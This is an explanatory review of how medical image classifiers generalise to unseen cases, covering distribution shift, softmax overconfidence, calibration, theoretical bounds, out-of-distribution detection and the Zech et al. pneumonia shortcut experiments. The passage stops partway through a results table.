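# Generalisation to unseen cases in medical image classifiers and the risk of confident errors

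## What it means for a trained network to generalise

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole, to one of a fixed set of classes, sometimes only two, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most of these programs are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, or weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer's rules. Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on cases that were not in its training data. It matters to hospitals because every patient who arrives after training is a new case.

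A classifier also reports its confidence in each answer, which is the probability the network assigns to that answer. When a wrong answer has low confidence, a doctor has a reason to look again. That warning is missing from a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with high confidence, and unfamiliar images may produce such errors.

### Training and the held-out test

*CheXNet* (2017), a well-known early medical image classifier, is a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of disease. To train such a network, developers collect images labelled with a diagnosis from a radiologist or a laboratory test. They feed in an image, compare the output with the label and compute a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is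 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over the whole collection, often dozens of times.

A large network can push this penalty close to zero on its own training images, partly by memorising them, so a good score on those images is little evidence that it will generalise. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual remedy of dividing the labelled images into three sets. The network learns its weights from the training set. Developers monitor its progress on a validation set to catch the point where it starts to memorise, and they use the test set only after training is over. If they return to the same test images after every revision, information about those images leaks into the design, and the test score becomes a less accurate measure of performance on new images.

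The test score stands in for a quantity that nobody can observe directly. If $f$ is the network, $X$ an image, $Y$ its true label and $P$ the population of patients, then

$$\text{true error}=\mathbb{P}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big(f(X)\neq Y\big),\qquad \text{test error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)\neq y_i\big).$$

The average error over $n$ test images is a fair estimate of the true error only if $n is large enough. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built on synthetic examples, shows that 70% accuracy on ten participants is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 93%. A larger test set narrows that range but does not help if the cases come from the wrong population. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the standard assumption that training, validation and test cases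 all come from the same distribution. Castro and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in clinical use.

An internal test uses held-out images from the same hospitals as the training data, while an external test uses images from other hospitals. According to a review of skin-lesion studies, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, researchers most often split a single dataset for training and testing, which can give a high score to a network that works only for one setting, one device and one group of patients.

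### Three kinds of unencountered case

Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray at the hospital that supplied the training images, on the same machine, a month after training ended. She is a new patient from a familiar population. An internal test approximates her situation well if the developers split the data by patient, so that nobody has images in both the training and test sets. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, holds 224,316 images of only 65,240 people. A random split by image would put some people's images in both sets, making the test easier than classifying images of new patients.

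Generalising to a new imaging condition or population is harder. Castro and colleagues imagine a clinic with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners using a network trained on research brain scans, which came from a more powerful 3-tesla scanner and mostly showed older patients. The clinic's images would differ in quality, and its different mix of ages would bring different brain sizes and tumours. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of metal from earlier surgery, which distorts a knee scan so that the ligament no longer looks as it did in training.

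Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the population of images a network was trained on and the one it is used on. Castro and colleagues classify shifts by what has changed, and their terms correspond roughly to those used elsewhere in machine learning.

| Shift | What differs between training and use | Example | Common other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Who the patients are | Age, sex, ethnicity | Covariate shift |
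| Acquisition | How a machine turns anatomy into an image | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Domain shift |
| Prevalence | The share of patients who have the disease | Screening clinic instead of specialist ward | Label or target shift |
| Manifestation | How the disease shows itself in the body | Different tumour shapes | Conditional shift |
| Annotation | How doctors assign the labels | Trainees instead of senior radiologists | Concept shift |

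Distinguishing between types of shift matters because the remedies differ. Under a pure prevalence shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it, sick patients look the same as in training, but there are more or fewer of them, so $P_{\text{train}}(Y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(Y)$ while $P(X\mid Y)$ is unchanged. Developers can correct for this by reweighting if they know the new prevalence. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that techniques that compensate for a new scanner fail when the prevalence has changed instead. Real shifts also tend to occur together. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the skin images used for training came from several US clinics and those used for the outside test came from Australia and New Zealand. The two sets differed in equipment, demographics,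 disease prevalence and season.

A network may also be given images of a disease or body part that it was never trained on. *Domain-Adaptive Diagnosis of Lewy Body Disease with Transferability Aware Transformer* (2025) starts from a dataset with three classes: normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The patients at the second site include people with Lewy body disease, a different dementia. Three of the methods compared have no figure for these patients in the results table because they cannot output that diagnosis. Some taxonomies do not clearly separate this problem from other changes in the data. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists a new disease in a pandemic under changes in the patient population, alongside scanner differences. This is statistically defensible, but it obscures the fact that a new disease, unlike a new scanner,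 may leave the network with no correct answer to choose.

### Why the network answers anyway

The reason lies in the last step of the arithmetic. The final layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class: $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}},$$

and the class with the largest $p_i$ becomes the answer, with that $p_i$ as its confidence. When the question is yes or no, one logit is enough, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ does the same job. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 3 gives 0.95.

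Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the trained classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". With $K$ classes, the largest probability is always at least $1/K$. A network with two classes, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", will return one of them for an X-ray of a knee, with at least 50% confidence. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the logits, the network's raw class scores. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.94, and so do logits of −6, −9 and −10. An image that matches every class badly can therefore receive the same confidence as one that matches a single class well. Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that the output has the form of a probability distribution but is not necessarily the true one.

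Engineers call this arrangement closed-set classification. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) contrasts it with open-set recognition, in which the program must also reject inputs from classes it has never met. Asking a program to reject such inputs does not ensure that it will. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on a public contest in which teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images of eight skin conditions. The test set of 8,238 images also included other conditions, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category. The best 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images of these other conditions as malignant. In a comparison with 18 dermatologists, the algorithms got 6% of the untrained conditions right and the dermatologists 26%, which is also low. Yet the algorithms beat the same dermatologists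 on most of the eight trained conditions, so their accuracy on those conditions was a poor guide to how they would handle others.

*Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 of those images. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* drops them before testing, which is reasonable for an eight-class design, but its score then doesn't measure performance on a quarter of the original test set.

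Chest X-ray networks often use a separate sigmoid for each finding, so every probability can be low at once. In practice, low probabilities for every finding are taken to mean a healthy chest. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, trained a network on three diseases after removing every image that showed any of six others, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. The network tended to label the missing diseases "no disease" when they appeared alone, but the effect was small. The chance that it scored a random sick patient above a random healthy one was one percentage point lower than for a network trained on all the diseases. On X-rays that showed only a missing disease, it did about three points worse than a network trained on such images without their labels. Much of what makes a chest look abnormal is evidently shared between diseases.

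### Scoring the answers

A yes-or-no classifier outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the operating threshold above which it flags the patient. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it then flags, and specificity the share of healthy cases it clears:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},$$

where $TP$ and $FN$ count the diseased patients whom the network flags and misses, and $TN$ and $FP$ the healthy ones whom it clears and wrongly flags. A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms.

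Baygin and colleagues give an example with 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients. The network flags 80 of the diseased patients and 90 of the healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90, but only 80 of the 170 flagged patients (47%) have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be 89% if half of all patients were ill and 0.8% if one in a thousand were. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate when 1% of patients are ill.

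To avoid committing to one threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the network scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}=\mathbb{P}(s_{\text{diseased}}>s_{\text{healthy}})+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}(s_{\text{diseased}}=s_{\text{healthy}}).$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it is perfect. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains why the AUC stays the same when prevalence changes. Sensitivity is calculated only from diseased cases and specificity only from healthy ones, so changing the ratio between the groups affects neither.

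Papers disagree about whether the AUC is misleading. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early detection of oesophageal cancer, argues that the AUC does not show the burden of false alarms when disease is rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling it misleading. The two positions are closer than they sound. The AUC is a sound measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, but it misleads readers who take it for an estimate of how many flagged cases will have the disease.

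### Calibration

Ranking also doesn't show whether a network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration matters because, as Penso notes, hospitals can use confidence to decide which images a physician reviews, an arrangement that depends on the network abstaining when it should.

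The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the $n$ test answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence there, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a classifier labels 100 chest X-rays with 95% confidence each and gets 80 right, all its predictions fall in one confidence bin, and the calibration error is $|0.80-0.95|=0.15$. A doctor who trusted the stated confidence would expect 5 mistakes, but there would be 20.

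The AUC does not measure this overconfidence. Suppose 50 of the patients have pneumonia, and the network gives 40 of them a disease probability of 0.95 and the other 10 a probability of 0.05. Of the 50 healthy patients, it gives 10 a probability of 0.95 and 40 a probability of 0.05. A random diseased case outranks a random healthy one with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ and ties with probability 0.32, so the AUC, which counts ties as half, is $0.64+0.16=0.80$. If every 0.95 is replaced by 0.80 and every 0.05 by 0.20, the calibration error drops to zero, but the AUC is still 0.80 because the order of the patients is unchanged. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with three sets of probabilities that share an AUC of 0.825, one underconfident, one about right and one far too extreme.

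Calibration describes groups of answers, so a good overall score can hide a small group of patients for whom the network's confidence is worthless. For example, a network might give 1,000 patients one answer each, all at 95% confidence. For 980 of them it is perfectly calibrated and gets 931 right. The other 20 have a disease it was never trained on, and it gets all of them wrong. Overall accuracy is still 93.1%, and the calibration error is 0.019, which most researchers would consider good.

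All of these figures need true labels. Castro and colleagues observe that images in real use come without them, which makes performance after deployment difficult or impossible to assess. When making a decision, a doctor has the image, the network's answer and a confidence score that may itself be wrong. The doctor may therefore be unable to tell, before harm occurs, that the network cannot judge a given image.

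## What mathematics says about unseen cases

Theory gives a firm, easily calculated guarantee for new patients from the population that supplied the test images. If the population changes, any guarantee depends on factors that a hospital cannot measure from its images alone.

### New patients from the same population

The test error is an average of $n$ zeros and ones, and in 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far such an average is likely to stray from its long-run value. As *AutoSpec* (2024) states the result, if the $n$ cases are independent, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

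$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\text{test error}-\text{true error}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get a test-set bound from this, let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of a misleading test. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 test images and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/2000}=0.043$, so the measured error lies within 4.3 percentage points of the true one in at least 95% of such tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The formula also works for sensitivity, but $n$ then counts only the diseased patients. If 50 of the 1,000 images show disease, the margin for sensitivity is 19 points. A test set large enough to measure accuracy may therefore be far too small to measure how much disease the network misses.

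Hoeffding's inequality gives loose limits because it must hold for every possible error rate. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) notes that the binomial distribution, which exactly describes the number of errors, gives tighter limits. For a network that gets 10% of 1,000 images wrong, the usual binomial margin is about 1.9 percentage points.

The formula requires that the test cases be independent, that they come from the population of interest, and that developers fix the classifier before looking at them. It doesn't include the size of the network or the resolution of the images. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound by fixing the classifier first, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the formula is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample was used for training.

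### Why the size of the network explains little

A guarantee based on training error alone would let hospitals do without a test set, but it is hard to obtain because training selects the network that happens to do well on the training images. If developers choose among 100 networks, a safe margin has to hold for all 100 at once, which raises it from 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points for 1,000 images. Training chooses among infinitely many networks, so theorists replace the count with a measure of flexibility. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of images that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

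Bounds of this kind become useless quickly. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* adds the following margin to the training error, where $d$ is the VC dimension:

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left[d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right]}.$$

A classifier that uses one flat boundary to separate cases described by ten measurements has $d=11$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, its margin is 76 percentage points. A medical image classifier has millions of weights, compared with eleven for this one.

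Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that loose arithmetic is only part of the problem. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels.

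The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A guarantee that depends only on the network's design and the number of training images applies to both runs, so it must allow for a gap of 90 points. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained network changes when one training example is swapped, because it also ignores the labels. Penalising large weights, a standard way to discourage memorisation, mostly failed to prevent it, although AlexNet could no longer fit the random labels with the penalty.

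Researchers have since learned a good deal about training, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why large networks generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from the random-label experiment that these networks are not a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, although they generalise well on natural data. The test-set bound still holds because it doesn't depend on knowing why a network works.

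### When the population changes

Hoeffding's inequality connects test images with the population they came from. It does not hold across populations, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out. The best-known substitute comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a network $h$ trained at an old hospital and used at a new one,

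$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}(h)+D+\lambda.$$

$D$ is a distance between the two populations of images. To find it, take any two classifiers that the network's design allows, and compare how often they disagree at each hospital:

$$D=\sup_{h,h'}\big|\mathbb{P}_{\text{old}}(h\neq h')-\mathbb{P}_{\text{new}}(h\neq h')\big|.$$

This is the largest difference that any pair can produce. Most papers define the distance as twice this value and then multiply it by a half. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, meaning the sum of the error rates at the two hospitals for $h^*$, the single classifier that minimises this sum.

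The bound comes from adding up three inequalities. At the new hospital, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $D$ higher than at the old hospital. At the old hospital, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. With invented figures of 8% for the error at the old hospital, 0.15 for $D$ and 0.04 for $\lambda$, the error at the new hospital is at most 27%. The actual error could still be 8% or less, because the bound gives only a maximum.

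The old hospital can measure the first term with its own test set. The distance depends only on images, and *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies the bound to text, notes that researchers can estimate it from finite samples of both populations. That estimate is of little use for large networks, because a family of networks flexible enough to fit random labels will usually contain two that agree on every sampled image from the old hospital and disagree on every one from the new. The estimated distance is then 1, its maximum, so the bound places no limit on the error.

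The best joint error is a worse problem because measuring it requires true labels from the new hospital. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that earlier researchers assumed this term was insignificant and neglected it. The paper's method estimates the term from pseudo-labels, which are a program's guesses at the missing diagnoses. This is workable for training but provides weak assurance, because the guesses are least reliable where the network performs poorly.

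Suppose the images at two hospitals are statistically identical, but the doctors at the second apply a different standard and give a fifth of the images the other label. The distance is zero, but no classifier can match both sets of labels on that fifth, so the best joint error is at least 0.2. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three kinds of term throughout the classic bounds and warns that removing the distance may not be enough. Some later bounds do not use $\lambda$. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that replaces it with the error that one hospital's true labelling rule would make at the other. This error still depends on how the new hospital's images should be labelled.

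### The effect of prevalence

A pure prevalence shift is easier to analyse. Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged patient has the disease. With prevalence $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{disease}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

A hypothetical network with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients at a specialist ward and 1,000 at a screening clinic.

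| | Ward, 30% prevalence | Screening clinic, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 270 of 300 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 of 700 | 99 of 990 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 79% | 8% |
| Cleared patients who have the disease | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Overall error | 10% | 10% |

The overall error is the same in both places, so a bound on the error, such as Ben-David and colleagues' result, cannot capture the difference. The change also has a benefit, since a negative result is much more trustworthy at the screening clinic than on the ward.

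A change in prevalence also makes the network's confidence unreliable. Suppose the network was well calibrated on the ward and gives an image a 95% probability of disease, or odds of 19 to 1. The odds of disease before anyone saw the image were 3 to 7, so the image multiplied them by about 44. At the screening clinic the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same image raises them to 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%. Unless someone corrects the network for the lower prevalence, it will still output 95%, so it can be overconfident even when the image is of a familiar kind.

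### Confidence far from the training data

The result most directly relevant to confident errors is in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function $\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many image networks apply it to the output of each internal unit.

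In this argument, an image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. For any image, some of the network's units are on and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern doesn't change, each class score is a linear function of the pixels, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. The patterns therefore divide the space into regions with flat sides. There are finitely many regions, so some must extend to infinity.

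Now take an image $x$ and multiply every pixel by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the point outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line which leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a last region and stay there. From then on, the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k,$$

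where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. The class with the largest slope, $v_k\cdot x$, pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between scores, so it tends to 1. Hein and colleagues need one mild condition, that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Exact ties between slopes can still occur, but only along a negligible set of directions, and hence the theorem holds for almost every image.

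Suppose a two-class classifier's scores for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" differ by 0.5. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. If the image stays in the same region and the constants $a_k$ are negligible, multiplying every pixel value by ten raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, even though this adds no evidence. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every score by one constant, delays this rise but does not prevent it.

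Whether a classifier stays confident far from its training images depends on its design. A radial basis function network scores an image by its closeness to stored training images, using terms of the form $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance to a stored image and $\gamma$ sets how fast the term shrinks with distance. When an image is far from all the stored images, every term is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and the confidence falls towards $1/K$ for $K$ classes. If the weights allow two scores to differ by at most 10, then once $\gamma r^2$ for the nearest stored image reaches 5, the difference is at most 0.07 and the confidence is at most 52%. In 2018 Hein and colleagues called a comparable guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

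The researchers also noted their theorem's main limit, which is that it does not apply directly to images because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They then multiplied images of random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images were outside the valid pixel range, but after the researchers projected them back into it, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

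Those inputs were artificial, and the networks did better on unfamiliar images that nobody had manipulated. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of its ten classes, 83% on plain noise and 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of other objects. The lower confidence gives some warning that an image is unfamiliar, but 76% is still high for photographs, most of which belong to none of the ten classes. When Hein and colleagues trained the network to give low confidence on noise, its confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%.

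That last figure is probably the most relevant to medicine. A chest X-ray of a patient with an unfamiliar disease still shows ribs, a heart and two lungs in the usual places, so it lies close to the training images. The theorem doesn't cover images in that region.

### Whether a program can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

If a network's own confidence is a poor guide, a second program might flag images unlike the training data and pass them to a doctor. This is called out-of-distribution detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say it is difficult because nobody can model every unknown population in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues posed the problem mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and treated it more fully in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution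 Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar images, approaches the best achievable error as its training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration. Detection cannot meet this standard for all possible populations, although ordinary classification can.

The first impossibility result concerns overlap, where the same image could come from either the population represented in the training data or a new one. For example, a faint shadow might appear in some healthy patients and in some patients with a disease absent from the training data. If the disease is very rare, the best policy is to accept such images as familiar, but if it is common, the best policy is to flag them. The training set is identical in both situations because it contains no patients with the disease, so no algorithm can choose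 correctly in both.

The problem remains even without overlap, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and a new image in a gap could be a familiar type that the sample missed or something new. For detectors built from fully connected networks, a simple kind of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable for some large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are $256^{50176}$ possible grey images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and learnability means only that the error eventually shrinks as the training set grows.

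Detecting unfamiliar images is learnable, under suitable conditions, when they differ from familiar ones in both content and style and there is a clear distance between the two groups. A knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier is plausibly such a case. Fang and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a method based on the nearest training images converges on the right answer. When unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection may not be learnable and call the theory an open question. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

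Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found the earlier results too pessimistic in some respects. They distinguish two standards. The stricter one, uniform learnability, requires a single training-set size that is enough for every population under consideration. The looser one requires that the algorithm always finishes and succeeds, but the number of images it needs can vary by population, with no fixed upper limit.

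| What is known about familiar and unfamiliar images | Learnable by the looser standard | Learnable by the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar images lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one group has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and familiar images form a convex set | No, with two or more pixels | No |
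| The same, and familiar images also have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper and is more pessimistic than the conjecture. The positive results rely mostly on one cautious procedure, which accepts an image only if it would be familiar under every possibility consistent with the training data. When a minimum distance separates familiar and unfamiliar images, the procedure accepts every image within that distance of a training image and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image. It flags many familiar images at first, but the rate of these false alarms falls towards zero as the training set grows.

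However, the algorithm has to know the minimum distance beforehand. A hospital would need to know how different an undiscovered disease will look, and some diseases may not look different at all. Convexity is also hard to believe for X-rays, since it would mean that the average of two patients' films is a familiar film. Garov and Chaudhuri tentatively suggest that practical detectors often succeed because real images and standard test collections have properties that make detection easier, and because the cases are average ones rather than the worst possible. If so, success on a standard collection is weak evidence that a detector will work at a hospital whose patients' images lack those properties.

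### What theory cannot settle

No theorem determines a particular hospital's best joint error, which might be 0.01 or 0.3, or whether its next unfamiliar disease will look strikingly new or almost normal. Because most of these results describe upper bounds or worst cases, they are consistent with a network that works well at almost every hospital and with one that fails at many.

A hospital can restore the first guarantee by labelling its own images. With 1,000 of them, it can estimate the network's error on its current patients to within 4.3 points. This estimate offers little protection to patients with rare conditions. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. By the same formula, the hospital would need 185 patients with that disease to measure the network's sensitivity to it within 10 points, which means collecting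 images from about 185,000 people.

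## Experiments on what the networks learn

When a network does worse at a new hospital, the scanners, the patients and the labels may all have changed. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. The best of these experiments suggest that networks rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease, such as a hospital's marker on the film. Geirhos (2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

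### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks with CheXNet's 121-layer design on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. In the pneumonia experiments, they used the Indiana images only for testing. No patient at NIH or Mount Sinai had images in both the training and test sets, so the results cannot be explained by the networks memorising patients.

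| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Share labelled as pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| AUC of the network trained at NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| AUC of the network trained at Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| AUC of the network trained at both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained only at NIH and the one trained only at Mount Sinai each did clearly worse at the other hospital system than at their own. Their performance dropped less at Indiana, and those drops could be due to chance. The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

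The score of 0.815 at Indiana was nearly 12 points below 0.931, but it was also the best that any of the three networks achieved there, so pooling the training data did not obviously worsen performance on Indiana's patients. The 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images.

The AUC compares pairs of diseased and healthy cases, and in a pooled test many of those pairs consist of one image from each hospital. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images. Its AUC on the pooled test was 0.861.

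The prevalences alone roughly reproduce this number. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. The rule ranks a random pair correctly with probability $0.92\times0.80=0.74$. It ties when both images come from the same hospital, which has probability $0.92\times0.20+0.08\times0.80=0.25$. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.86. Pooling two populations with different prevalences makes the hospital a predictor of pneumonia, even though a change in prevalence within one population does not change the AUC.

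False alarms follow the same pattern. Zech and colleagues set each threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The network trained on both systems then cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test but only 23% at Indiana, where it would have raised about 2,900 false alarms to find 38 of the 39 cases. It also cleared only 23% of the pneumonia-free images from NIH, so the weakness was already present at a hospital that had supplied training data, but it was not visible in the pooled score.

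The predicted risks were unreliable too. On a plot of actual against predicted risk, a slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, so large differences in predicted risk corresponded to tiny differences in actual pneumonia. For the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4, so the predictions varied far too little.

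### Recognising the hospital from the image

A network can exploit a hospital's pneumonia rate only if it can identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source, and it was correct for 99.95% of the test images from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that subtle differences in image processing or compression may be responsible.

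A network sorted 6,254 portable radiographs from a single hospital, Mount Sinai, into inpatient and emergency department images without a mistake. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later discovered, only by looking through the images by hand, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Training and testing at one site therefore does not protect against a network using the department to predict pneumonia, because an internal test includes images from the same two departments, with the same difference in pneumonia rates.

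### Changing only the pneumonia rates

A network may be able to recognise a hospital without using that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether it does use it, Zech and colleagues built five groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every group had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women, but the groups differed in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each group, then tested it on held-out patients with the same division and on the unchanged Indiana images.

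The study's preprint, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), tabulates all five results. The third column below is calculated from the prevalences in the same way as above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from ranking by hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
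| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
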